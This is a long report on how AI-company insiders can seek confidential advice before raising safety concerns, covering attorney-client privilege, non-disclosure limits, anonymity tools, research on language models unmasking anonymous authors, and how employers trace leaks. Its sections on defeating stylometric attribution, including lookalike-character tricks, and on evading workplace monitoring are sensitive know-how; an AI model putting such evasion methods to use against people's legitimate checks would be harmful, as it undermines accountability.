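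Raising a concern internally carries a similar risk. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026), reprinted from the Wall Street Journal, says the three had fought to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders examine them. When a story about less visible reasoning reached the press, people known for that campaign were obvious suspects, whether or not they had anything to do with it. An insider who speaks up under her own name may become a suspect in any later leak on the same subject. The anonymous hotlines reduce this risk, as long as the report doesn't reveal who wrote it.

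The order of the conversations also matters. If Labenz had gone to OpenAI's board before he consulted his friends, the company could not have used his talks with friends as its reason for removing him.

These cases show that informal consultation can end in dismissal, even for respected researchers who believed they had their managers' support. We can't infer how often this happens, because the cases all come from a single company and the many conversations AI researchers have with outsiders that cause no trouble don't make the news.

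The public accounts don't suggest that Aschenbrenner or the three researchers used Third Opinion, Psst or any other advice service, so their dismissals aren't evidence about whether such services protect people. An anonymous question sent through Third Opinion is harder for a company to trace than a Signal chat, and gives it less to object to. But the company still hasn't approved the contact, and nobody knows how OpenAI would have reacted if its security team had found a Third Opinion login on one of those phones.

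## How far the law keeps the conversation secret

The Signal messages between OpenAI's safety researchers and Ryan Greenblatt were encrypted but not legally privileged, because nobody in the conversation was acting as a lawyer. If OpenAI had sued, a court could have ordered the researchers or Greenblatt to produce any surviving messages. This is the strongest argument for seeing a lawyer first. But privilege only limits what a court can later obtain, not what the insider's contract allows her to share, so she can breach a non-disclosure agreement even if no court ever sees the conversation.

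### What privilege covers

The usual American test for attorney-client privilege has three parts, which Judge Rakoff (2026) of the federal court in Manhattan restated in *United States v. Heppner*. The communication must be between a client and a lawyer, they must intend to keep it confidential and actually do so, and its purpose must be legal advice. Judges apply the test narrowly because courts can't use privileged messages as evidence.

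Privilege protects the communication but not the facts in it, as the US Supreme Court held in *Upjohn v. United States* in 1981. An engineer who emails her lawyer that a safeguard failed can keep the email secret, but she has to answer if she is later asked under oath whether the safeguard failed. A document that wasn't privileged in the client's hands also doesn't become privileged when the client sends it to a lawyer, which Rakoff treats as settled law.

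An insider doesn't have to hire the lawyer to get this protection. Under California law, anyone who consults a lawyer to hire one or get advice counts as a client. In *Barton v. U.S. District Court* (2005), a federal appeals court applied this rule to people who had filled in a law firm's online questionnaire about the antidepressant Paxil. They had ticked a box agreeing that the form created no attorney-client relationship, but the court held that their answers were privileged because they had written them hoping to find a lawyer.

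That ruling helps people who contact Psst through its web form. Psst's notice to tech workers, *Psst… do you work at a tech or AI company?*, tells everyone who uses the Safe that they are "protected by legal privilege". This is probably right for a person who asks for advice now, and reasonably arguable for someone who asks for advice only if there is a match. It is much less certain for someone who stores a private, datestamped note and asks for nothing, because a court could decide that this person was using the lawyer only for storage.

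A lawyer can claim privilege for a client known only by a login. The insider should keep her login details, because she may have to show later that she was the person who used them. Once the lawyer knows a client's name, the name itself usually isn't privileged. In *Baird v. Koerner* (1960), a federal appeals court made an exception for taxpayers who had paid overdue tax anonymously through a lawyer, but later courts have kept that exception narrow.

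### How an insider can lose it

The privilege belongs to the client, who can waive it without meaning to. Forwarding the lawyer's email to a colleague will usually waive it, and bringing a friend to the call may too. Clients also commonly lose the privilege by using their employer's equipment. In *Holmes v. Petrovich Development* (2011), a California appeals court let an employer use emails that an employee had sent to her lawyer from a work computer. The company had warned staff that it might inspect their messages, and the court compared her emails to talking loudly with her lawyer in the employer's conference room with the door open.

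If Psst matches two colleagues, they can share a lawyer and keep their joint discussions with that lawyer secret from the company. But if they later sue each other, neither can use attorney-client privilege to keep those discussions out of the case.

Privilege also fails when a client wants the lawyer's help to commit a crime or fraud. If an engineer asks in good faith whether she may keep a copy of a test report, her question stays privileged even if the answer is no. A question about how to get into a colleague's account without leaving a trace is not privileged. An engineer who has already copied files can generally tell a lawyer so in confidence, as long as she wants advice about her legal position and not help concealing what she did.

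The exception poses a risk to AI insiders because stealing trade secrets is a federal crime. A company could argue that a lawyer who advised an insider on passing documents to a journalist was helping with a theft. The company would need some evidence of this before a judge would agree to read their messages in private.

### The lawyer's duty of confidence

Lawyers also owe their clients a professional duty of confidence, which is wider than privilege. It covers everything the lawyer learns in connection with the case, including what other people say, and it applies outside court as well as in it. It also largely protects people whom the lawyer turns away. But it is easier to override than privilege, because a judge can order a lawyer to reveal information that is confidential but not privileged.

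Most US states base their rules on the American Bar Association's model rules, which let a lawyer reveal a client's information to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury. This exception rarely matters in employment disputes, but if an insider describes an AI model that is about to help someone attack a hospital, the lawyer may be allowed to warn somebody without the insider's consent. California's narrower rule applies only to a criminal act that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, and the lawyer must normally tell the client before revealing anything. Anyone worried about imminent mass harm should ask at the start which rule applies and what the lawyer would do.

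### Conversations with people who aren't lawyers

People who ask AIWI to recommend a support organisation see a warning that the conversation has no legal privilege and could come out in later proceedings. The same is true of Third Opinion. AIWI has acknowledged that a court could force it to hand over conversations it has not yet deleted. Encryption wouldn't prevent this, because the team has to be able to read the questions to answer them.

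AIWI's 21-day rule protects only conversations deleted before a legal demand arrives, because destroying the data after that could itself be an offence. Even after deletion, the insider may have kept a copy, and an expert may have taken notes. Experts accept confidentiality terms that forbid them to talk, but a private contract doesn't excuse anyone from obeying a court.

Third Opinion's server is in Germany, which offers some practical protection. An American company would normally have to ask a German or British court for help getting the data, which is slow and may fail. AIWI relies mainly on having nothing valuable to hand over, since a question that names no company and contains no secrets would do little damage in court. This is a sensible design, but it protects only insiders who follow the instructions, and if a frightened person writes too much, no legal privilege protects what they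 wrote.

It is less clear whether privilege covers conversations with Protect, the British charity. A solicitor oversees its advisers, and English law can extend privilege to staff whom a lawyer supervises, but a caller should ask Protect to confirm that this applies. Conversations with Whistleblower-Netzwerk's volunteers have no such protection, so a German court could call a volunteer as a witness.

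### Experts who work for the lawyer

An insider who needs a technical opinion on confidential details can try to get it through a lawyer. The American rule comes from *United States v. Kovel* (1961), in which a federal appeals court considered an accountant who worked for a firm of tax lawyers. The court reasoned that a lawyer who can't follow a client's figures needs someone to explain them, just as a lawyer might need an interpreter, and that this person's presence shouldn't destroy attorney-client privilege. A machine-learning researcher could play the same role for a lawyer who can't tell a failed safeguard from a harmless bug.

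AIWI is too confident when it tells insiders that this kind of arrangement protects communications with experts from future subpoenas. In *Kovel*, the court held that there is no privilege if the client really wants the accountant's advice rather than the lawyer's. A lawyer deciding whether a company misled its investors may need an expert to explain what the test results meant, which fits the rule well. The claim to privilege is weak if an insider only wants to know whether a model is dangerous and sends the question through a lawyer to keep it secret.

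If an insider exchanges messages with an expert through Third Opinion before AIWI introduces that expert to her lawyer, those messages stay unprivileged. The expert's work is much harder to keep secret if the lawyer calls the expert as a witness, because the other side can ask what the opinion rests on. A careful lawyer would hire the expert in writing, explain the legal question the expert is helping with, and have someone else testify.

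### Questions typed into a chatbot

Many people who work on AI would ask a chatbot a worrying question before they asked a person. Courts began to rule on such conversations in February 2026. Bradley Heppner, a company executive facing fraud charges, had used Anthropic's Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence after he learned that he was the target of an investigation. He later gave the reports to his lawyers. FBI agents found about 31 of them when they searched his home, and the government asked for permission to read them.

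Rakoff ruled that the documents were not privileged. Claude is not a lawyer, and Anthropic's privacy policy at the time allowed the company to train on users' conversations and disclose them to third parties, including regulators. Heppner had also used Claude on his own initiative, and Claude disclaims giving legal advice. Rakoff found this last point a closer question than the others. He wrote that if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as their agent, like the accountant in *Kovel*.

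Heppner's counsel said that some of what he typed into Claude had come from them. Rakoff answered in a footnote to the ruling that Heppner had waived any privilege in that information by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. An insider who pastes her lawyer's email into a chatbot to get a plainer explanation could lose protection for the email in the same way.

Other courts have protected people's AI conversations. *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) summarises four such civil rulings, from Michigan, Colorado, Texas and New York. In the New York case, *Assini v. Hayward*, the judge threw out the plaintiffs' subpoena to OpenAI for the defendant's whole ChatGPT account. In the Texas case, *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*, the judge held that using ChatGPT did not waive protection, but the litigant still had to hand over pages that didn't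 qualify for protection and list every document from the other side that it had shared with the chatbot.

Lawyers disagree about how deep the conflict goes. Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) describes the Texas decision as an express rejection of Rakoff's reasoning, while Lee and colleagues think the judges faced different circumstances, since Heppner was a criminal defendant who used a consumer tool without telling his lawyers. The disagreement matters less for an insider who hasn't yet reported anything, because all four civil rulings rest on the work-product doctrine, which protects material people prepare for a lawsuit they are in or expect. An engineer wondering whether a failed test is serious usually isn't preparing for a lawsuit. She would have to rely on attorney-client privilege, and the four rulings are of little help there.

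None of the five rulings comes from California, where OpenAI is based, so an insider there can't count on them. She can write her notes for the lawyer on paper or in a document on her own computer. Rakoff distinguished Heppner's documents from confidential notes that a client prepares for a lawyer, because Heppner had first shared his with Claude.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to non-profits

In August 2025, OpenAI began demanding documents from non-profits that had criticised its plan to restructure as a for-profit company. The demands were part of a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a rival company. Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, counted at least seven recipients, including LASST, which offers AI insiders privileged legal advice.

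OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was paying its critics, but according to Field, many of the subpoenas also asked for the names of everyone who had ever funded the organisations and for all their documents about OpenAI's restructuring. LASST reportedly also had to look for everything it held on SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and on AB 501, a state bill that might have blocked the restructuring.

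The Midas Project, a watchdog with one employee, had the most obvious problem with sources. It had published a long report on OpenAI that drew on confidential conversations with former staff. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, said in an interview quoted by Futurism that OpenAI wanted to know which former staff the group had talked to and what it had told them. The Midas Project could object that the request was too broad or irrelevant, but it had no attorney-client privilege in those conversations because it doesn't give legal advice.

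Jason Kwon defended the subpoenas as a standard way to gather information in a lawsuit. He said the company wanted to know whether Encode, another recipient, was working with OpenAI's competitors (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*). Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, so the question about Musk is reasonable, but the brief doesn't explain why OpenAI also asked for Encode's communications about SB 53, the California safety law then before the legislature. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field it was "really hard" to see how the requests were relevant to the case.

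The non-profits seem to have given up little. Encode replied that it had no funding from Musk and would hand over no documents, and Goldman reports that OpenAI had not responded by 10 October. Lawyers told Johnston that he didn't have to produce everything, and by late October he had avoided doing so. A judge in the case had already complained in August about how much material OpenAI was seeking. That month a magistrate judge also blocked further requests about Musk's offer to buy OpenAI, according to *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025), though that decision did not concern the non-profits. The German broadcaster DW reported that the court dismissed Musk's claims in May 2026 because he had sued too late. His lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

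Even an unsuccessful subpoena costs its recipient money. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, and its general counsel estimated that this saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston tried to buy legal insurance afterwards, and every insurer refused. A support organisation that spends its budget on defending its files has less left to help insiders.

Neither Field nor Goldman reports that OpenAI asked LASST for its clients' files, or that LASST handed any over. But the request about AB 501 shows how a dispute about something else could involve client files. If an OpenAI engineer had emailed LASST for legal advice about the restructuring, her email would have been about the bill's subject. LASST could have withheld it as privileged, but US rules normally require the recipient of a request to describe what it is withholding, which can reveal that somebody sought advice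 and roughly when. An email from her urging LASST to lobby for the bill would not have been privileged, because lobbying isn't legal advice. It is safer for insiders who deal with an organisation that does both to keep the two subjects in separate messages.

### What a non-disclosure agreement lets an insider tell a lawyer

Federal law partly addresses American insiders' fear that even talking to a lawyer breaks their contract. Under section 1833(b) of title 18 of the US Code, nobody is liable under federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to an attorney, or to a government official, "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". Employers are supposed to mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements. An employer that doesn't can still sue an employee for taking trade secrets, but it can't recover punitive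 damages or its legal fees from that employee under the federal trade-secret statute.

The condition is a problem for the insiders who most need advice. An engineer who suspects that her company lied to investors about a safety test clearly meets it, but one who thinks a planned release is reckless and yet lawful may not, because she suspects no violation. The second engineer can say that she wants to find out whether a law applies, which fairly describes most first consultations, but her employer could cite the word "solely" to argue that she doesn't meet the condition.

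The immunity has other gaps. It refers to trade-secret law, so a company might still sue for breach of contract, although a court would probably be reluctant to punish someone for showing her lawyer what she needed advice on. It doesn't excuse breaking into a system to get the information. It also mentions attorneys and officials but not the technical experts an attorney hires. A lawyer who wants to show an expert the design of a safeguard has to consider whether the immunity covers that, or whether the expert can work from a description that reveals no secrets.

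The immunity also doesn't necessarily end a lawsuit early. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurer sued an employee who had taken documents from the office and given them to his lawyer. He invoked the immunity, but the federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case because it didn't yet know what the documents contained or how he had used them. An insider is in a much better position bringing a lawyer three relevant pages than the whole folder.

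The SEC's Rule 21F-17 helps less directly. It forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating with the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule doesn't mention conversations with a private lawyer, but it means a lawyer can tell an insider to ignore a clause that requires the company's permission before she contacts the SEC. In 2015 the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 over a similar clause, although it knew of nobody the clause had stopped from contacting it. The SEC has also applied the rule to privately held companies.

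According to National Law Review's *An AI Whistleblower Bill is Urgently Needed* (2025), the 2024 complaint to the SEC alleged that OpenAI's agreements not only required staff to get permission but also made them waive payments that Congress created for whistleblowers and keep the agreements themselves confidential. An employee who takes that last term literally might think she can't show the agreement to a lawyer, but a court would be very unlikely to enforce it that way. California goes further for many exit agreements by requiring employers to tell departing staff of their right to consult a lawyer and give them at least five business days to do so.

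An insider can therefore start by giving the lawyer the agreement and a general description of the problem, much as LASST's intake instructions suggest. The lawyer can then work out which confidential details matter and whether the immunity covers them before the insider reveals any.

### Britain, Germany and lawyers abroad

British law is simpler. Section 43D of the Employment Rights Act 1996 protects disclosures a worker makes "in the course of obtaining legal advice", and section 43J voids any contract term that would prevent them. The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that the information shows one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger. A danger to somebody's health or safety is enough, even if nobody has broken the law. An engineer in Google DeepMind's London office could therefore tell a solicitor about a lawful but dangerous model with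 more confidence than a colleague in California could.

German law relies more on the lawyer's own duties. A lawyer who reveals a client's secret commits a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. Lawyers can also refuse to testify about what a client told them. Germany's trade-secrets act permits disclosures that protect a legitimate interest, including those that expose illegal acts or "other misconduct" when this serves the public interest. The act probably permits telling a lawyer about conduct that is wrong but legal, though it has no clause as explicit as the British one.

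German law protects papers in a lawyer's office less fully than American readers might expect. Prosecutors investigating Volkswagen's diesel emissions seized files from the Munich office of Jones Day, the law firm Volkswagen had hired to run an internal investigation. In 2018 the Federal Constitutional Court rejected complaints against the seizure. The courts had read the main ban on seizing lawyers' papers as a protection for people accused of a crime, so an insider who is only a witness might not be protected. Such an insider has good reason to leave the original documents alone and describe them to the lawyer in person.

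An insider in one country may find that the only free lawyer who understands AI is in another. Privilege may still protect their conversation. California's evidence code recognises a lawyer licensed in any state or nation, and even someone the client reasonably mistakes for one. German law is less clear about an American lawyer with no German admission. Often the bigger problem is that a lawyer generally may not advise on the law of a place where they have no licence, and might get it wrong. A California lawyer could tell an engineer in Berlin what American securities law allows, but not whether her German employment contract lets her go to the press. She may also need a local lawyer, and the two can work together without exposing what she tells them if they set up the arrangement properly.

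AIWI describes Psst's privileged consultations as "barred in California". This almost certainly means that Psst's lawyers belong to the California bar, though a European reader could take it to mean that California forbids the consultations.

### One sentence and three listeners

An engineer in San Francisco writes, "Our model passed the cyberattack test only because managers removed the hardest tasks." Her company keeps its test methods secret, and it has told investors that the model passed the full test. She suspects this was illegal. The table shows the likely legal status of her sentence for each recipient, assuming she sends it from her own phone.

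| Listener | Does she break the law or her contract by sending it? | Could a court obtain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Third Opinion | Probably a breach of contract, and perhaps of trade-secret law, because AIWI is neither an attorney nor a government official | Yes, from AIWI until it deletes the message, from any expert who has read it, or from her |
| A lawyer she asks for advice | No breach of trade-secret law, since she suspects a violation; a contract claim would probably fail | No, unless she waives the privilege or wanted help with a crime |
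| A friend | The same breach as with Third Opinion | Yes, from the friend or from her |

It makes little difference if the friend is a lawyer, because privilege applies only if the engineer asks for legal advice, and a remark over dinner may not count. If the friend is her husband, American law may keep their private conversation out of court, but the non-disclosure agreement has no exception for spouses.

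Under AIWI's rules, she may not send the sentence to Third Opinion. Its team would presumably ask her to rewrite it, but only after they had read it. She could instead ask when a developer should tell the public that it has changed a safety test. That question contains nothing confidential, so she could ask the experts or the friend without breaking her agreement, though a court could still obtain it. If she has already sent the friend the original sentence, she should tell the lawyer. The lawyer can keep her account of the mistake secret, but the message on the friend's phone is still evidence.

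## Whether anonymity holds

Legal privilege can stop a court from reading what an engineer wrote to her lawyer, but her company may still work out that she contacted one. The vast majority of Psst's new clients wish to stay anonymous, according to GIJN. The advice services use strong tools for this, but the tools mainly protect the message and the route it takes, and an employer searching for a source can usually find better evidence elsewhere.

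### What each tool hides

Tor sends a connection through a chain of volunteers' computers, so the website at the other end can't see the visitor's network address. AIWI's *The AI insider’s OpSec & Privacy Toolkit*, a guide to digital security, warns that an internet provider can still see that someone is using Tor unless they connect through a bridge, an entry point that Tor doesn't list publicly.

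In December 2013, a Harvard student used Tor to email bomb threats to the university. According to the FBI's affidavit, Harvard found that he had used Tor on its wireless network in the hours before the emails arrived, and he confessed when agents questioned him, so nobody had to break Tor. An engineer who used Tor to open Third Opinion's form on her company's network could stand out in the same way, especially if few of her colleagues use it.

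GlobaLeaks and SecureDrop are open-source systems that let people send a message without an account or an email address. The sender gets a code and uses it to come back and read the reply. Third Opinion runs on GlobaLeaks, and Whistleblower Aid uses SecureDrop, which was built for newsrooms. In SecureDrop's standard set-up, the recipient decrypts messages on a computer that never goes online.

Hush Line is a simpler web form that encrypts a message for one particular lawyer or journalist. Psst's co-founder Jennifer Gibson has one, *Submit a message to Jennifer Gibson*. Senders need no account and can leave the contact field blank. The form also opens in an ordinary browser, but this reveals the sender's network address to the site, so people who want complete anonymity have to use Hush Line's separate Tor address.

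Signal encrypts messages and calls. Users need a phone number to register, but they can give each other a username instead. Signal keeps very little data. When US prosecutors subpoenaed it in 2016, it could tell them only when an account was created and when it last connected.

Tails is an operating system that starts from a USB stick and erases the session when the user shuts it down. AIWI recommends Tails for the most sensitive work, along with Whonix, which isolates the user's activity inside a virtual machine.

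| Tool | What it hides, and from whom | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Tor | The user's network address, from the website | The use of Tor, to the local network and internet provider |
| GlobaLeaks and SecureDrop | The sender's name and contact details, from the adviser | Anything identifying in the message, and the login code if someone finds it |
| Hush Line | The text of the message, from Hush Line | The sender's network address, unless they use Tor |
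| Signal | The text of the message, from Signal and the phone network | The conversation, to anyone holding either person's unlocked phone |
| Tails | Traces of the session, from anyone who later examines the computer | Anything the user sends, and whatever a camera in the room can see |

### Third Opinion's defences

AIWI runs Third Opinion's Tor-only server itself, in Germany, rather than renting space on a shared machine, because flaws such as Meltdown and Spectre can let one customer's program read another's data. The server's disks are encrypted, and GlobaLeaks separately encrypts the messages it stores. The team reads the messages on computers running Qubes, an operating system that keeps programs in separate compartments so that a malicious file opened in one can't easily reach the others.

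AIWI sets a minimum strength of 200 bits for its own passwords and keys, or about 10⁶⁰ possibilities. An attacker making a trillion guesses a second would need far longer than the age of the universe to try them all. An attacker would more likely target the insider's laptop or send her an email that appears to come from AIWI. AIWI says it will never send an insider an unprompted email asking for sensitive information, and it tells people to check the digital signature on any message that does.

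Disk encryption mostly protects a machine that is switched off. A server has to stay on, so the second layer of encryption matters more, though it can't stop a court order.

AIWI says that GlobaLeaks is "regularly pen-tested and audited", meaning that specialists try to break into it. The developers of GlobaLeaks and SecureDrop both publish outside audits of their software. These audits offer reassurance about the code, but not about whether a particular organisation has installed it properly, and AIWI names no audit of its own server. Publishing one would be an easy way to earn trust from users who can understand it.

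Tests of the other tools suggest that users are a weaker point than the software. When the security firm Radically Open Security audited Tails in late 2024, it found no way to break in remotely. The flaws it found were useful only to an attacker who had already taken over part of the system. In 2016, cryptographers found no major flaws in the design of Signal's protocol. But in a usability study the same year, 21 of 28 computer science students failed to check correctly that they were talking to the right person. AIWI tells insiders to carry out this check, which Signal has since redesigned.

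Tor has also been hard to use. In a 2017 study, 79% of attempts to connect from simulated censored networks failed, often because people were choosing settings at random. Tor's developers then changed the design, and an engineer in San Francisco or London would rarely be on a censored network anyway. But she could still choose the wrong browser. AIWI's invented employee, Tom, reaches Third Opinion through a Tor window in the Brave browser. Brave recommends the official Tor Browser to people whose safety depends on anonymity.

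AIWI promises not to act on a question without the user's consent, but it declines to guarantee anonymity, because "100% security is never possible" and many of the weak points are on their side.

### The laptop and the phone

Encryption can't protect a message from software that records the screen while someone types it, which is one reason to avoid work devices. AIWI also rules out personal devices that a person has used for work or brings into the office, which would exclude most engineers' phones. The phone inspections at OpenAI in 2026 show the risk of using such devices. AIWI offers preconfigured devices to people who need them.

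Parts of AIWI's toolkit are less careful. It recommends photographing documents with a personal phone, then says never to handle sensitive evidence on a personal device tied to one's identity. It also suggests using websites such as Smallpdf to remove hidden data from PDFs, but uploading a confidential test report there would give another company a copy.

The toolkit also urges people to secure evidence before anyone suspects them, but Hush Line tells them not to take confidential information from work before they have talked to a lawyer. Hush Line's rule is much safer for someone who only wants advice, since copying files leaves a record and a first conversation doesn't require the files.

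### Naming an author from a single text

An insider who gets all of this right still has to write something, and the text itself might identify them. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave language models one text at a time and asked who had written it. The models had no web access, no list of possible authors and no writing samples to compare.

The largest test asked AI models to identify anonymous reviewers for ICML 2020, a leading machine-learning conference. It drew on 15,136 reviews by 3,342 researchers, who are much like AI insiders. Nobody had ever published the reviews or the reviewers' names, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier, was right 49% of the time, and the weakest of the five models, DeepSeek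 V4.1 Flash, was right 5% of the time.

Desai and colleagues then gave Fable 5.2 the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers and a sample of 2,000 reviews. Its accuracy rose from 55% to 76%. The highest possible score was 84% because some reviewers had kept their names off the list. The model identified the reviewer for about nine in ten of the reviews whose writers were on the list.

People are much worse than language models at identifying anonymous authors. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, gave human researchers and language models anonymised papers and the same short lists of possible authors, all experts in closely related fields. The humans' first choice was right 11% of the time, and the models' was right 42% of the time.

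The danger depends heavily on how much a person has published. Fable 5.2 identified 76% of the ICML reviews by people it rated as very familiar and none by people who were unfamiliar to it. On Reddit, it identified the account behind 69% of comments by users with more than 500 posts in a community over the past year, but only 2% of those by users with no earlier posts there. A well-known safety researcher is therefore far more exposed than an engineer who has written only internal documents. But the engineer may not stay safe, because giving Fable 5.2 more time to reason raised its accuracy on slightly familiar accounts from 8% to 38%.

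Short texts are harder to attribute. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000 words, though each group had only about 30 stories. A question to Third Opinion may be only a few sentences long, so its style probably reveals less than the ICML figures suggest.

The facts in a text can identify its author even if the style doesn't. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) had AI agents search the web for the people behind anonymised profiles from Hacker News, a technology forum. The agents correctly identified 226 of 338 users and were right in 90% of the cases where they gave a name. Each search cost between $1 and $4. These users had publicly linked their accounts to LinkedIn (the researchers removed the links for the test), so they had probably been less careful than a worried insider would be.

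A second test by Lermen and colleagues is closer to pre-disclosure advice. It used partly redacted interviews, published by Anthropic, in which scientists described how they used AI in their work. The agents appear to have identified 9 of 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. Despite the redactions, the description of the work was often enough to identify the scientist.

### When the employer has a list of suspects

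An employer trying to identify an anonymous writer may have eight suspects and years of their emails, while a stranger has to choose among everyone who writes. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, compared the two situations by testing an agent on news articles, using an older model, GPT-4.1. They scored the results with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the agent misses the right author or picks the wrong one. When the agent had to decide whether one named journalist had written an article, it scored 0.67 with 10 samples of that person's work and 0.83 with 500. When it had to choose among ten named journalists, the score fell to 0.36. With no list of suspects, its top three guesses included the right name only 16% of the time, even with a database of journalists' work to search.

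An employer could easily accuse the wrong person with such a test. Suppose it catches the real author 83% of the time and wrongly flags an innocent colleague 17% of the time. If one of eight suspects wrote the text, the test would flag an average of 0.83 authors and 7 × 0.17 = 1.19 innocent colleagues, so a flagged person would more likely be innocent than the author. A company might still treat the result as a lead and start checking phones.

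The employer can try any of this only if it obtains the text. A question to Third Opinion goes only to AIWI's team and the chosen experts, so a company would normally see it only through a leak, a court order or a careless expert. An expert might, for example, paste the question into a chatbot run by the insider's employer.

### Does rewriting with a local model help?

AIWI advises insiders to disguise their writing style by having a language model on their own computer rewrite the question, which keeps the draft away from commercial chatbots. It links to a guide to Ollama, a program for running such models.

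Several experiments have tested rewriting. In *Personalized Author Obfuscation with Large Language Models*, Shokri, Levitan and Levitan (2025) used Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a good home computer, to paraphrase texts by 25 reviewers and bloggers. In *I Am No One*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) used an even smaller model and compared plain paraphrasing with a guided version, in which the model analyzed five samples of a person's writing and then avoided that person's habits. Zhang and Zhang made a similar comparison, and Desai and colleagues tested plain rewriting on reviews that six researchers volunteered.

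| Experiment | Rewriting model | What the attacker had to do | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shokri and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Decide whether a known person wrote the text | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Khan and colleagues, plain | Llama 3.2 3B | Choose among 10 bloggers | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Khan and colleagues, guided | Llama 3.2 3B | Choose among 10 bloggers | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Zhang and Zhang, plain | GPT-4.1 | Decide whether a named journalist wrote the article | 0.83 | 0.76 |
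| Zhang and Zhang, guided | GPT-4.1 | Decide whether a named journalist wrote the article | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Desai and colleagues | Gemini 4 Argon | Name the reviewer, with no list | 41% | 15% |

The first five rows are F1 scores and the last is accuracy, so the table shows how much rewriting helped in each experiment but not which attacker was strongest.

Rewriting helped in every case Shokri and colleagues tested, and small models did well. Llama hid authors better than the much larger GPT-4, whose paraphrases left the attacker with an average score of 0.63. But results varied widely between people. The attacker's score fell from 0.99 to zero for one film reviewer, but only from 0.89 to 0.83 for one restaurant reviewer. An insider can't easily tell how well rewriting would hide her.

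The least encouraging result comes from *Occluded Oculus* (Dilworth, 2026), which used Ollama, the tool AIWI suggests. A local model rewrote an essay by the privacy activist Eric Hughes in the voice of an invented person, but standard software still attributed the rewrite to Hughes. The test was very small, with one essay and three possible authors, and the software had the original essay for comparison. An employer wouldn't have the insider's original draft unless she kept it on a work computer.

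Dilworth did fool the software by inserting invisible characters and replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets. The trick is a poor choice for an insider, because software can strip the characters out and anyone who notices them will know the writer had something to hide.

None of these experiments tested a small local model against Fable 5.2, so AIWI's advice is reasonable but unproven against the strongest attacker. Guided rewriting did better than plain paraphrasing in both direct comparisons. Insiders can do it at home by giving the local model a few samples of their own writing and asking which habits to remove. They may do better still by giving the model bare notes and letting it write the whole question. In Desai and colleagues' tests on published reviews, the models identified the author of only 1–4% of the reviews that a detector had labelled AI-generated.

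Rewriting can also change the meaning. In one of Khan and colleagues' examples, an article "on human stupidity" became a piece about "human behavior patterns". If a model turned "the safeguard failed" into "the safeguard showed mixed results", the experts would answer a milder question. The insider has to check every claim in the new version. Rewriting also won't keep her anonymous if the claims themselves identify her.

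The Third Opinion team's help with rewording offers some extra protection, but it happens on a call, and AIWI's instructions for the call don't mention the insider's voice. In a field this small, somebody on the team could recognise the voice. An insider worried about this could ask to do everything in writing.

### How employers trace leaks

The modern workplace is "more heavily documented" than ever, according to Compliance Week's *How modern investigations actually solve data leaks* (2026), yet companies often assume that they will never find the source of a leak. Opening a file, printing it or copying it to a USB stick can leave a record. In *Reducing data exfiltration by malicious insiders*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre tells organisations to keep such records in case prevention and live monitoring fail. A company that noticed nothing at the time can therefore still check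 these records months later.

An investigator may need little evidence to identify an anonymous source, as the case of Reality Winner shows. Winner, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, printed a secret report in 2017 and mailed it to The Intercept, a news site. *Reality Winner and the Age of Insider Threats*, an article by the data-security company Varonis, explains that printing records narrowed the search to six people, only one of whom had been in email contact with The Intercept.

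Varonis attributes Winner's identification to nearly invisible dots that the printer left on the page. The FBI's affidavit describes creases in the copy that the journalists showed to officials, which suggested it was a printout, and an internal check of who had printed it. It doesn't mention the dots. Winner's emails to The Intercept were about a podcast. The site ran a SecureDrop server, but using it wouldn't have erased the printing record or the emails.

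An AI company could investigate in much the same way. If a newspaper reports that managers removed the hardest tasks from a cyberattack test, the company can list everyone who opened the results, then look among them for anyone who had objected or knew the journalist. *Information Leaks*, by K2 Integrity, a firm that investigates leaks, also mentions bugged offices and former employees who still have access, so a careful company would look beyond its current staff.

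Such searches may be getting easier. Gibson told GIJN that after Frances Haugen leaked Facebook's documents, the technology industry seemed to conclude that it should lock down information and "surveil our employees better". Mark MacGann, who carried suitcases of Uber documents to a Geneva hotel in 2022, thinks nobody could do that today.

All these methods start from a leak. A person who only asks for advice, takes no documents and describes no unusual event gives an investigator very little to trace, and the company may never have a reason to look. The risk of being identified rises sharply if the same concern later appears in the press, even if somebody else leaked it.

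### What anonymity costs the insider

AIWI doesn't know who Tom is and has no address for him, so it can't help him recover his code if he loses it. The experts' answers would stay on the server until they are deleted, and he would have to start again. Writing the code down prevents this, but the paper would connect him to the service, so he should keep it well away from work and from anything that explains what the code is for.

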